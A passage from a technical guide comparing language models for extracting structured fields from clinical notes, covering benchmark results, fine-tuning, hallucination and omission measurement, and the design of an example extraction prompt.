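| Sample medical transcripts (96) | 0.833 / 0.670 | 0.869 / 0.787 | 0.876 / 0.795 |
| Intensive care (25) | 0.810 / 0.808 | 0.843 / 0.859 | 0.855 / 0.858 |
| i2b2 hospital notes (0) | 0.798 / 0.703 | 0.852 / 0.739 | 0.872 / 0.744 |
| Seconds per note | 1.7 | 8.9 | 45 |

BERT nearly matched Llama on entities from the outpatient clinics, which supplied most of the training notes. On the i2b2 notes, which were kept out of training, it scored 7 points lower than the larger Llama. Processing a million notes would take BERT about 20 days, the smaller Llama more than three months and the larger Llama about 17 months. The larger Llama also needs two graphics processors. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend BERT for hospitals that already have plenty of labelled notes, and Llama where labels are scarce.

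BERT also produced more false positives than Llama. As a tagger, BERT can only label text already in the note, so its false positives were real phrases with the wrong label or boundaries. The number of false positives is therefore a poor measure of how often a model invents text.

*Do LLMs Surpass Encoders for Biomedical NER?* found a similar trade-off between accuracy and speed on four sets of research abstracts and one set of Reddit posts about drug use. The better of two small decoders, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, beat the best encoder by about 2 points of F1 on three sets of abstracts and lost by half a point on the fourth. It led by 8 points on the Reddit posts, but that test set contained only 80 entities. The decoders did particularly well on names of three or more words. They typically took about 2 seconds per passage, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 seconds for the encoders.

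*Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition* (2026), a study of about 20,000 Japanese case reports, found that encoders did better than decoders on longer phrases. The models had to extract whole findings, such as a statement that an antibody level was raised, together with its value. The researchers trained each of six decoders in two ways, once to rewrite the sentence with markers around the important phrases and once to label the existing text, as an encoder does.

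The best encoder, with 125 million parameters, reached an F1 of 0.758. The best decoder, with 70 billion, reached 0.713 when it rewrote the sentence and 0.739 when it labelled the text, so labelling closed more than half of the gap. The rest may come from the architecture, since these decoders saw only the words before each token, or from their lighter training. Arsenyan and colleagues' older comparison also could not easily separate the effects of architecture and training.

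The Japanese study's scoring also did not penalize a decoder for changing parts of the sentence outside the phrases it was meant to extract.

The largest gap in favour of encoders comes from *From BERT to generative AI* (Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025), which used 2,013 pathology reports and 413 radiology reports from a lung-cancer cohort. The best encoders reached an F1 of 0.87 to 0.88 on the pathology reports, while several decoders scored between 0.18 and 0.30. The decoders had high precision and mainly failed by missing entities. At a precision of 0.90, for example, an F1 of 0.30 would mean that a decoder found only 18% of the entities. Arzideh and colleagues reasonably call such models unsuitable for comprehensive extraction, but their result is not evidence that decoders invent more entities than encoders do.

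A fine-tuned decoder can do much better than this. In *Two-Stage Extraction of Clinical Course Information From Psychiatric Discharge Summaries*, a fine-tuned Mistral model reached an F1 of 0.925 for symptoms and episodes and generally beat a clinical version of BERT. The choice between encoder and decoder seems to depend heavily on how many labelled notes a team has, how long the target phrases are and what form the output takes.

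### Prompted models on lung-clinic notes

Chen and colleagues at Stanford compared 12 decoders but no encoders. Each model and three specialists answered the same yes/no questions about 100 notes from a clinic for interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that scar or inflame the lungs. The team ran every question ten times.

The accuracy of seven models did not differ significantly from that of the specialists, who averaged 96.2%. The best model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with 97.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 92.0%, lower than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 95.5%, but the team had refined its prompts on GPT-4o, and the wording may have suited some models badly. When the two gpt-oss models had to choose among seven categories of lung disease instead of answering yes or no, their accuracy fell to 91.1% and 88.0%. All 12 models tested are now old.

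A model answering a yes/no question cannot invent a measurement, but it can still give an unsupported "yes". About 4.5% of gpt-oss-120b's "yes" answers were wrong, compared with 46.5% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. These figures don't measure how often answers were unsupported, partly because the prompt allowed some inference. It included an instruction to answer "yes" to lung disease if the patient was taking nintedanib, a drug for lung scarring, even if the note named no diagnosis.

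None of these researchers measured unsupported values. Chen and colleagues discuss hallucination but report accuracy, and the encoder comparisons report matches with a gold standard. These results can help a team choose a model that finds what is in the note, but the team would have to measure separately how often it fills a field that should be empty.

### What fine-tuning changes

In ordinary fine-tuning, the model sees a note and its correct record, and training raises the probability of each correct token:

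loss = −(sum of log P(correct token), given the note and the correct tokens before it)

Suppose the model gives `null` a probability of 21% for the left eye's acuity, as in the earlier example with invented scores. That token adds 1.56 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 90%, the token adds only 0.11. Training can raise the probability this way only if some of the training notes lack an acuity.

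Updating all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many teams use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA keeps each large weight matrix fixed, adds the product of two thin matrices to it, and trains only the thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices 16 numbers wide, the team trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Hu and colleagues used LoRA with compressed weights to train their 70-billion-parameter models on a single graphics processor.

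The clearest evidence that fine-tuning reduces invented text comes from messages and survey answers written by patients. In *PVminerLLM*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) had models label what patients wrote about matters such as housing or shared decisions, and quote the words supporting each label. The researchers then checked whether each quotation appeared exactly in the source. The table shows the share of quotations that did not.

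| Model | Prompted with two examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10.16% | 1.32% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.03% | 1.31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.58% | 0.88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.87% | 0.73% |

After fine-tuning, the smallest model misquoted less often than the largest one did with a prompt alone. Recall for the supporting passages also rose, from 40% to 83% in the smallest model and from 56% to 89% in the largest, so the models did not reduce misquotes by quoting less. However, the check for misquotes counts a harmless change of punctuation as a hallucination and misses misattributed evidence, where a genuine quotation is attached to the wrong label.

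Training on local clinical notes can also make an open-weight model perform about as well as a commercial one. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, Yoshihara, Maeda and colleagues (2026) extracted symptoms and vaccinations from Japanese primary-care notes. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 on 622 notes and tested it on 151. The 27-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 0.906, against 0.875 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted with 18 examples. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.035 to 0.140, so either model could be better.

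Yoshihara and colleagues also report specificity, which for extraction is the share of absent items that the model correctly did not report. Averaged across nine categories of item, it was 0.969 for the fine-tuned Gemma and 0.918 for Claude, so Gemma reported about 3% of the absent items and Claude about 8%. This is close to the rate a team needs when comparing models, which is how often each model fills a cell that should be empty. It still depends on the physicians' labels, and a single physician labelled 70% of the test notes.

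### Penalising confident errors

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to produce the right answer but doesn't evaluate what it would have written by itself. Abumelha, AL-Malaise AL-Ghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes*, added a second training phase that does. Medical students wrote the notes while taking a US licensing exam. The exam had ten cases, each with a fixed list of features to look for, such as "no relief with asthma inhaler".

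In the first phase, they fine-tuned Mistral Nemo, an open-weight decoder, on notes, feature lists and the experts' extractions. The second phase worked like this:

1. The model extracts features from a training note. Software averages the token probabilities of each feature and adjusts the result to give a confidence score.
2. The software compares each extracted feature with every feature in the gold standard and keeps the best similarity score, *s*, which runs from 0 to 1. The basic penalty for hallucination is 1 − *s* if *s* is 0.3 or less, and 0.7 × (1 − *s*) if it is higher.
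3. It then searches in the other direction. A gold-standard feature whose best match scores below 0.5 counts as missing.
4. Penalties apply only to wrong answers given with a confidence above a threshold, which rises from 0.6 to 0.7 during training. They grow with the model's confidence.
5. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus 0.2 times the hallucination penalty and 0.5 times the penalty for missing features.

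An extraction with a similarity of 0.1 has a basic penalty of 0.9, and one with a similarity of 0.6 has a penalty of 0.28. Missing features weigh more because recall was lower than precision after the first phase.

The main test covered 1,839 notes with 20,360 annotated features.

| Model | Hallucinated features | Missing features |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with examples, no training | 3,081 (15.1%) | 6,376 (31.3%) |
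| First phase only, 100 training notes | 465 (2.3%) | 957 (4.7%) |
| Both phases, 700 training notes | 311 (1.5%) | 708 (3.5%) |

The paper's headline result is the fall from 3,081 to 311, a reduction of 89.9%. But ordinary fine-tuning on 100 notes achieved 94% of that fall, and the rest came from using the confidence penalty together with seven times as many training notes. The precision figures better show the penalty's own effect, which is useful but much smaller than the headline result suggests. With 700 training notes in both cases, the second phase raised precision from 0.974 to 0.988 under the study's more lenient matching rule, roughly halving the share of wrong extractions.

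Abumelha and colleagues also scored each feature against the gold standard rather than the note. In one case, the model extracted "Denies dyspnea" from the note, but they counted it as a hallucination because the annotators had marked only "negative shortness of breath", which means the same thing. The model made a real error when it gave "tylenol did not help" as evidence that an asthma inhaler had not helped. A coder who followed the strict rule would accept the first answer and record misattributed evidence for the second.

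Before scoring, software also removed any extraction it could not find in the note, for every model including the untrained one. Many of the 3,081 hallucinations may therefore have been text from the note that the annotators had not marked, or had marked for another feature. Penalising such answers teaches a model to imitate the annotators, including their oversights. Since the test notes came from the same ten cases as the training notes, the result may not hold for hospital records.

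The confidence scores became less accurate in one respect and more accurate in another. Abumelha and colleagues used two measures:

- expected calibration error = the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after sorting answers into bands of similar confidence
- Brier score = the average of (confidence − result)²

Over five rounds of training on 100 notes, calibration error rose from 0.060 to 0.147, while the Brier score improved from 0.087 to 0.036 (lower is better for both). Average confidence stayed at 0.84 as F1 rose from 0.819 to 0.986, so the model became underconfident.

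Calibration error and the Brier score can move in opposite directions. In a simplified example, a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.84. If 84% of the answers are right, calibration error is zero and the Brier score is 0.134. If 98.6% are right, calibration error rises to 0.146 because 0.84 is now too low, but the Brier score falls to 0.035 because fewer answers are wrong. The calibration error and Brier score in this second case are close to those in the study. A team that wanted to send uncertain values to a human reviewer would first have to recalibrate such a model's scores on labelled notes, because a score of 0.84 would not mean an 84% chance of being right.

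### Privacy and small local models

Clinical notes are confidential, and commercial models usually run on servers outside the hospital. Before sending any notes, Chen and colleagues signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Such agreements can prohibit a provider from keeping the data or training on them. The team also used text patterns to remove names, birth dates and record numbers, but warn that these patterns are too brittle to protect privacy by themselves.

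An open-weight model can run inside the hospital, so the notes never leave it. In the Stanford test, gpt-oss-20b ran on a single graphics processor and reached 97.0%, compared with 97.3% for OpenAI's commercial o1. Yoshihara and colleagues trained their Gemma models on one processor in a closed environment.

Local models also make a study easier to repeat. Chen and colleagues accessed OpenAI's models through a gateway that did not report which version was used. For the local models, they could publish the identifier of the exact weights, so another team can download them.

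A hospital takes a risk if it chooses a model because it fits the available hardware and then uses it without training it. Fodeh and colleagues' smallest model misquoted one passage in ten when they only prompted it. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that small models trained to reason step by step tend to depart more severely from a supplied text. Fine-tuning does not always make a small model as accurate as a larger one. Yoshihara and colleagues' fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter Gemma reached an F1 of only 0.822, significantly below the larger version. Bigger local models can also do poorly on difficult fields. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, Llama 3.3 had an accuracy of 59.4%, and MedGemma, Google's medical model, had 69.3%.

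### Recent frontier models

Published tests on clinical notes cover older models than those now on sale. One of the most recent, *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on hospital discharge summaries. The models had to assign codes from SNOMED CT, a standard dictionary that gives each medical concept a number. Depending on the model and the set-up, 11% to 19% of the codes they wrote did not exist in the current US edition.

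When software instead retrieved five candidate codes for each phrase and the model picked one, invented codes almost disappeared. But Claude Opus 4.6's F1 fell from 61% to 23%, so many of the codes it picked must have been real but wrong for the phrase, perhaps because the right one was not among the five. Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent and used its competing commercial system to help label the test set. They acknowledge that this biases the F1 scores, but it does not affect the count of nonexistent codes, which depends only on the dictionary.

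A program can reject a nonexistent code, but not a real code used in the wrong place. *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* found that the two errors were about equally common when GPT-5 was tested on reports of brain-tumour operations.

Codes are also unusual fields because the note rarely contains them. The model has to recall them from training, so it could copy every acuity accurately and still get the codes wrong. The 11% to 19% range is therefore a poor guide to how often these models would invent an ordinary value.

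Somewhat newer results are available for extracting stated values from research papers. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested models on laboratory measurements of how strongly a heart-muscle protein binds calcium. GPT-5.5 reported 95.7% of the expected details correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 90.6%. The models also returned many extra entries, from 1.9 per expected result for Opus 4.7 to 3.6 for Kimi K2.6. Some of these may be real measurements that nobody had asked for, so the number of extra entries is not a hallucination rate either. Results varied widely between papers. On one paper, Opus 4.7 scored 0% and Kimi K2.6 scored 94.3%.

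None of these tests covers GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. Hospitals that want to use one of these models will have to test it on their own notes.

### Why general hallucination scores are a poor substitute

General benchmarks cover new models much sooner, but many of them do not test extraction from a document. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which the company Artificial Analysis runs on new models. The test is closed-book, so the model answers from memory with no document to consult. The published score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. A model that gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 20 scores 20. If it had also declined the 30 it got wrong, it would have scored 50.

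A closed-book test measures whether a model answers only when its training supports the answer, whereas extraction requires the note to support it. The answer "anti-VEGF injections" can be right in a closed-book test but unsupported in a patient's record, as it was for the woman with dry macular degeneration. A model that cannot answer questions about these drugs can still copy their name correctly from a note. A closed-book score therefore cannot show how often a model that guesses on general questions will also give unsupported answers about patients.

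Benchmarks that supply a document are closer to extraction than those that test a model's memory. Google's FACTS benchmark scores answers from a document separately from answers from memory, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*.

A faithfulness score can mislead if it doesn't count omissions. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) tested whether models could retrieve facts hidden in long documents when told not to make anything up. ChatGPT-5-mini scored almost perfectly on faithfulness in the same tests where it failed to retrieve the facts, because it refused to answer.

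## Writing the prompt and the list of fields

The wording of the prompt and the list of fields affects how often the model invents values and how often it misses real ones. Researchers usually publish a finished prompt without testing each instruction separately, so several common recommendations rest more on reasoning than on measurement.

### Restricting the model to the note

Most extraction prompts tell the model to take values only from the note, as Arsenyan and colleagues' guided prompt did. This makes an empty field more likely but doesn't rule out an invented value. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool for hospitals in Taiwan whose model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The developers rewrote the prompt to forbid new values and inferences, and they had nurses confirm every handover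 note. They still considered the remaining risk unacceptable for vital signs, so the software now displays the recorded numbers directly. They report no error rates for either prompt, so readers can't tell how much the new instruction helped.

A prompt can also forbid specific kinds of guesses. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records*, researchers told Microsoft Copilot to return "Not documented" when a score was absent or ambiguous, and not to infer or impute one. For the eye-clinic note, the prompt could tell the model not to copy one eye's acuity to the other or infer a disease from a drug.

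### Present, denied and not stated

*Using large language models to extract information from pediatric clinical reports* (Danhauser, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 100 fictitious German letters about children. One field asked whether the child had a proven or probable genetic condition and allowed only the answers "true" and "false". If a letter says nothing about genetics, the model has to answer "false", which is also the answer for a child whose genetic tests were normal. GPT-4o mini scored 100% on this field, but a researcher could not use its output to count the children whose doctors had ruled out a genetic condition.

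A field with three allowed values ("present", "denied" and "not stated") distinguishes these cases. It also gives the model an acceptable answer when the note lacks the information, which probably helps, since Mo and colleagues' models chose "uncertain" more readily when it was a listed option. For a measurement, `null` serves the same purpose as "not stated".

Disease entries also need a "possible" status and a field for the person concerned, two distinctions that the i2b2 labels make as well.

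### Defining each field and its unit

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving large language models for clinical named entity recognition via prompt engineering*, built a prompt in layers and measured the effect of each. They started with the task and output format, then added definitions and rules from the annotators' guidelines, and then rules based on errors the models had made on training notes, such as that consultation procedures are not tests. The models are now old, but few later studies separate the layers this way. The table gives GPT-4's precision, then recall, under relaxed matching.

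| Prompt | Synthetic discharge summaries | Vaccine safety reports |
|---|---|---|
| Task and format | 0.762 / 0.852 | 0.599 / 0.568 |
| Definitions added | 0.752 / 0.919 | 0.743 / 0.593 |
| Rules from past errors added | 0.777 / 0.908 | 0.727 / 0.650 |

Definitions helped GPT-4 find more entities in the discharge summaries but slightly lowered precision. In the safety reports, they mainly removed wrong answers. The rules from past errors then raised precision and lowered recall on the summaries, but lowered precision and raised recall on the safety reports. A team therefore can't assume that a more detailed definition will reduce unsupported values, and has to test the definition on its own notes.

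Field definitions probably matter most where a note contains several possible values for one field. In the radiation-oncology study, *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, the model's accuracy was 98% for the planned start date of treatment but 17% for the date of the ECOG score (a rating of how well a patient copes with daily life) at the three-month follow-up. For the second date, a model has to decide which visit counts as the three-month follow-up, and a definition could state how many weeks before or after the three-month mark are acceptable.

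The unit also belongs in the field's definition. Danhauser and colleagues asked for body weight in kilograms and age in completed months or years. Four models extracted every weight correctly, but every letter stated the weight, so this result does not show what the models would do if it were missing. GPT-4o got every age in years right but only 72.5% of the ages in months, which require more exact arithmetic.

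It is safer to have the model extract the birth date and the admission date, then calculate the age in code. Danhauser and colleagues tested a similar approach for a hypothetical study of children aged two to five with an infection. When they asked Llama 3.1 70B directly whether a child was eligible, its F1 was 81.1%. When they calculated eligibility from its separate answers about age and infection, F1 rose to 97.5%. GPT-4o improved by 2.5 points, while GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 got slightly worse.

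### Quotes and mention numbers

The Copilot prompt also required a supporting passage from the note with every value, so that a reader could trace the value back to the text. *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, a study protocol, has the model tag phrases in the original text, and software will discard any phrase that is not in the note. Neither source describes a comparison with a prompt that doesn't ask for quotes, so the main proven benefit is that someone can check the value afterwards.

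The order of the quote and value keys may matter. If the quote comes first, the model generates the value after copying the relevant passage. If the value comes first, the model has to find support for an answer it has already given, which could encourage misattributed evidence. An empty field should have an empty quote, because no passage in a note shows that something is missing from it.

A quote may still leave its location unclear if the same words appear twice, as "macular degeneration" does in the eye-clinic note. In *Pub2FedIE*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) address this by prompting the model for each entity's exact text, its type and its "occurrence", which is 1 for the first appearance of that exact string in the text, 2 for the second, and so on. The mother's disease is therefore "macular degeneration", occurrence 2. If there are no entities, the model must return an empty list.

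A second prompt contains one entity, its position in the text, and instructions to extract related details such as dosage, negation or the person concerned. It does not require occurrence numbers for those details, so a detail is still hard to locate if its wording appears more than once in the text.

Cao and colleagues used these prompts with two small models they had fine-tuned, and did not test versions without the numbers. The model can also miscount. Software can reject "occurrence 3" of a string that appears twice, but this check misses a 1 written instead of a 2, which would link the entry for the mother's disease to the mention of the patient's. Asking for a longer quote as well, such as "Mother had macular degeneration", gives a second way to find the right place.

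### Worked examples

A few-shot prompt includes notes with their correct records to show the output the team wants. In an early study, *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors*, Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues (2022) asked a version of GPT-3 to list the drugs in 105 short extracts from notes and to mark each as active, discontinued or neither. Without an example, some outputs included things that were not drugs, such as a procedure. Adding one example raised precision from 0.83 to 0.92 and recall from 0.87 to 0.90.

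When the example contained no drug with the status label "neither", the model rarely used that label. The average F1 across the three status labels was 0.69 with no example, 0.62 with one ordinary example, and 0.71 with an example that showed all three labels. An example that showed all three but assigned them wrongly still reached 0.66. A prompt for clinical notes should therefore show "denied", "not stated" and an empty measurement at least once each, or the model may rarely use them.

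More recent methods choose different examples for each text. *Relation Extraction Capabilities of LLMs on Clinical Text* (Aidynkyzy, Dikenelli and colleagues, 2026) gave four models a sentence with two marked entities and asked which of eight i2b2 relations linked them. With random examples, DeepSeek-V3 reached an F1 of 0.842 in English. With examples chosen for similar wording, entities and relations, it reached 0.906, and the other three models also improved. But "no relation" was not an option, so the test cannot show whether similar examples make a model more likely to invent a link.

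Examples in the prompt also introduce values that do not belong to the patient. If the example patient has a left-eye acuity of 20/30 and the real note gives none, the model may copy 20/30 into its output. It is unclear how often this happens in clinical extraction. A team can easily find out by giving the example patient an implausible value, such as 20/37, and searching the output for it.

Answers can also leak the other way, from test notes into the prompt. *Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries* (2026) describes a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the extraction questions to score better against known answers. Although the model was instructed to leave out anything related to the answers, a checker found leaked answers in 45% to 65% of samples across four datasets, one of them made up of clinical case reports. The researchers filtered out the leaking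 questions. Without such a filter, a team could test a prompt that already contains the answers.

Setting aside some clinical notes for writing the prompt prevents the simpler version of this problem. In *Deriving Real-World Evidence from Non-English Electronic Medical Records*, researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a short dictionary of breast-cancer terms and positive and negative examples for each field. They made up some examples and excluded the one real patient used as an example from validation.

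### Step-by-step reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. It helps with many mathematical problems, but *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* found that it usually lowers performance on clinical text. The study covered 95 models and 87 tasks in nine languages, including entity extraction, classification, question answering and summarisation. Each model did every task twice, once told to give only the answer and once told to reason step by step first.

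Reasoning lowered the average scores of 82 models (86.3% of those tested). GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 out of 100, and DeepSeek-R1 from 44.2 to 42.1. No model gained more than 2.2 points. Weaker models lost more, with an average relative drop of 9.9% in the bottom fifth and 5.8% in the top fifth. Four other wordings of the prompt, tried on four models, also lowered scores.

The loss grew with the length of the reasoning. Compared with direct answers to the same items, GPT-4o's loss rose from about 5% on the shortest tenth of the reasoning texts to about 15% on the longest tenth. Reasoning that led to wrong answers contained more numbers, units and abbreviations, which are also common in the fields researchers want to extract. Scores fell less when the reasoning mentioned more of the medical concepts in the source text.

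A judge model, OpenAI's o3, then looked for errors in the reasoning of four models.

| Error in the reasoning | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.3 70B | Me-LLaMA 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7.7% | 23.1% | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| Omission | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 87.8% |
| Incomplete reasoning | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 96.8% |

A clinical expert who checked a sample of 200 agreed with at least 97% of the errors the judge had flagged in each category. The expert also noticed models treating past conditions as current ones. But the audited tasks were predicting death and diagnosing disease, so the percentages are not hallucination rates for extraction. They also cover only the reasoning condition and do not establish that reasoning caused the errors. All 95 models are now old, and some of the overall loss may come from unreadable answers, since one analysis included only models that gave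 a valid response more than 90% of the time.

Reasoning can still help where a field requires a calculation or a choice between labels. Danhauser and colleagues tried it on four fields and kept it for age in months, age in years and study eligibility, but not for the list of medical specialties. Aidynkyzy and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 scored only 0.718 with a fixed reasoning template and no examples. It scored highest, 0.918, with well-chosen examples that each ended with one short sentence of explanation. Without those explanations, the same examples scored 0.906, a difference of six of the 500 test sentences. For a value stated outright in the note, a short quote is probably a better use of tokens than a paragraph of reasoning.

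### How much to put in one call

A team can ask for every field in one call or make a separate call for each. Separate calls keep the instructions short, but asking about a single field can imply that the note contains a value for it. Agrawal and colleagues first used one prompt for active drugs and another for discontinued drugs, both with the words "if any". When a note contained two active drugs and no discontinued ones, the second prompt usually returned an active drug. A single prompt that asked for all drugs with their status avoided this. They also suggest asking first whether the note contains any discontinued drugs and requesting the list only if it does. They describe the problem from experience and give no rates, and their model is four years old.

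Separate calls also require more processing. The median patient in Fuchs and colleagues' registry study had about 36,000 tokens of reports. Extracting twenty fields in twenty calls would mean processing about 720,000 tokens of reports, unless the software could reuse its processing from earlier calls. A reasonable compromise is to group fields that the model could confuse with one another, such as the visual acuities of both eyes or all the statuses of a drug, and to use separate calls for unrelated groups.

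Splitting a long note makes each piece easier to search, but most pieces will not contain any given value, so the model has more chances to invent one. Suppose the model invents a value 5% of the time when the text has none. If a team splits a note that lacks the value into four pieces and accepts any value that comes back, the chance of an invented value is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, assuming the pieces are independent. A split can also separate a list of diseases from the heading "Family history", so that the model records a mother's illness as the patient's. Using the whole note avoids both problems if it fits in the model's context window, though the model may overlook a value in a very long text. If a note has to be split, each piece should repeat its section heading, and the software should record which piece supplied each value.

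### Retrieved text

Some systems search a database for helpful text, such as a guideline, a dictionary entry or a similar note, and add it to the prompt. The model reads the added text and the patient's note as one input, so it can copy values from either.

If the software adds a passage on macular degeneration that says "anti-VEGF injections are the standard treatment for the wet form", the model might list the injections among this woman's treatments and support them with a genuine quotation from the guideline. Similar notes are riskier still, because they contain another patient's measurements in the expected format. Improving the search makes a copied value look more plausible, because the notes it finds are more like hers.

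The prompt should therefore mark where the patient's note begins and ends, and state that values and quotes may come only from the text between those marks. Later checks of the quotes should search only the note, not the whole prompt. Where possible, a team can limit the added text to definitions that contain no patient data.

### Invention and omission

Telling the model to leave doubtful fields empty will usually remove some real values along with the invented ones. In a made-up example, the team adds a stricter instruction and reruns the model on the earlier test set of 1,000 cells, of which 300 have a gold value and 700 are empty.

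| | Original prompt | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right values | 270 | 247 |
| Wrong values where the note has one | 15 | 10 |
| Omissions | 15 of 300 (5.0%) | 43 of 300 (14.3%) |
| Inventions in empty cells | 35 of 700 (5.0%) | 8 of 700 (1.1%) |
| F1 | 0.871 | 0.874 |

The stricter prompt removes 27 inventions but adds 28 omissions, and F1 hardly changes. Readers need both the invention rate and the omission rate, because the 77% fall in inventions doesn't show the added omissions, and F1 alone would suggest that the instruction had no effect. Someone screening patients for a trial might prefer the first prompt, because staff will review the patients it finds but will never see the ones it misses. Someone building a table that nobody will check might prefer the stricter one.

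How strict the prompt should be also depends on the model. In Jain and colleagues' breast-cancer study, GPT-4o mini had low precision on one receptor, and GPT-5 nano had a recall of 62.2% on another. Jain and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 nano was more likely to miss values than to fabricate them, though some of the apparent misses may be failed outputs, which they recorded as "not reported". A warning against guessing might help GPT-4o mini but make GPT-5 nano miss more values.

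For yes/no findings, a graded answer lets a team choose the balance between missed cases and false alarms after the model has run. Saha and Edgcomb (2026), in *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction in Behavioral Health*, had Llama models rate the evidence for a finding from −3 (strong evidence against) to 3 (strong evidence for). Raising the cut-off from 1, which accepts weak evidence, to 3, which accepts only strong evidence, reduces false alarms but misses more cases. They chose the cut-off that maximised sensitivity + specificity − 1, which gives both error rates equal weight, but a team more concerned about one error could choose a different cut-off. Their 600 notes were synthetic, and they present the results as a demonstration.

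If a judge model counts the errors, its prompt has to include an instruction to look for omissions too. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, one judge's prompt included a sentence instructing it not to flag information missing from a clinical note. Deleting that sentence did not help the judge find omissions. It improved only when the researchers explicitly told it to look for them.

### A prompt for the eye-clinic note

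The prompt below combines these choices. Its fictitious example patient has a made-up drug and an unusual acuity, so that any values copied from the example are easy to spot.

```text
Extract the fields below from the eye-clinic note between
NOTE BEGINS and NOTE ENDS. Return one JSON object and no other text.

RULES
1. Take values and quotes only from that note. Do not take them from
   these instructions, the example or your medical knowledge.
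2. Fill in "quote" first. Copy the shortest passage that supports the
   whole entry, exactly as written.
3. If the note does not give a value, write null for the value and
   the quote. For smoking, write "not stated" and a null quote.
4. If the note gives a value, record it, even if the wording is
   unusual or abbreviated.
5. Do not infer a disease from a drug, or one eye's result from the
   other's.
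6. "text" is the name exactly as written. "occurrence" is 1 if this is
   the first time that exact string appears in the note, 2 if it is
   the second, and so on.

FIELDS
age_years: age in completed years, as a number.
sex: "female" or "male". Words such as "woman" or "he" count.
smoking_now: "present", "denied" or "not stated".
smoking_past: the same three values. "Denies smoking" refers only to
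  current smoking.
acuity_right, acuity_left: visual acuity as a fraction in feet,
  written as text.
diseases: every disease named, including relatives' diseases.
  eye: "right", "left", "both" or null.
  person: "patient" or the relative named.
  status: "present", "possible" or "denied".
drugs: every drug or supplement the patient takes.
  dose: number and unit as written, or null.
  given_for: the disease the note links it to, or null.
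If there are no diseases or no drugs, return an empty list.

EXAMPLE (a different, fictitious patient)
Iritis in the right eye. Possible cataract. Father had glaucoma.
Denies diabetes. Smokes daily. Takes examplol.
Visual acuity: left eye 20/37.

{
  "age_years": {"quote": null, "value": null},
  "sex": {"quote": null, "value": null},
  "smoking_now": {"quote": "Smokes daily", "value": "present"},
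  "smoking_past": {"quote": null, "value": "not stated"},
  "acuity_right": {"quote": null, "value": null},
  "acuity_left": {"quote": "Visual acuity: left eye 20/37",
                  "value": "20/37"},
  "diseases": [
    {"quote": "Iritis in the right eye", "text": "Iritis",
     "occurrence": 1, "eye": "right", "person": "patient",
     "status": "present"},
    {"quote": "Possible cataract", "text": "cataract",
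     "occurrence": 1, "eye": null, "person": "patient",
     "status": "possible"},
    {"quote": "Father had glaucoma", "text": "glaucoma",
     "occurrence": 1, "eye": null, "person": "father",
     "status": "present"},
    {"quote": "Denies diabetes", "text": "diabetes",
     "occurrence": 1, "eye": null, "person": "patient",
     "status": "denied"}
  ],
  "drugs": [
    {"quote": "Takes examplol", "text": "examplol",
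     "occurrence": 1, "dose": null, "given_for": null}
  ]
}

NOTE BEGINS
68-year-old woman with dry macular degeneration in both eyes, taking
AREDS vitamins for it. Mother had macular degeneration. Denies
smoking. Visual acuity: right eye 20/40.
NOTE ENDS
```

A correct answer has "denied" for current smoking, "not stated" for past smoking and `null` for the left eye's acuity. It lists the mother's macular degeneration as occurrence 2 and links the vitamins to the patient's own disease. Nobody has tested this exact wording, so a team that adopts it should first run it on notes set aside for prompt development and count how often the model invents or omits information.

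## Getting output that software can read

The eye-clinic prompt specifies one JSON object and no other text, but a model can fail to follow that instruction or make a syntax error, and either can cause a parse failure. The parseability rate is the share of outputs that a standard program can read in the requested format. It doesn't measure whether the values are true.

### How output breaks

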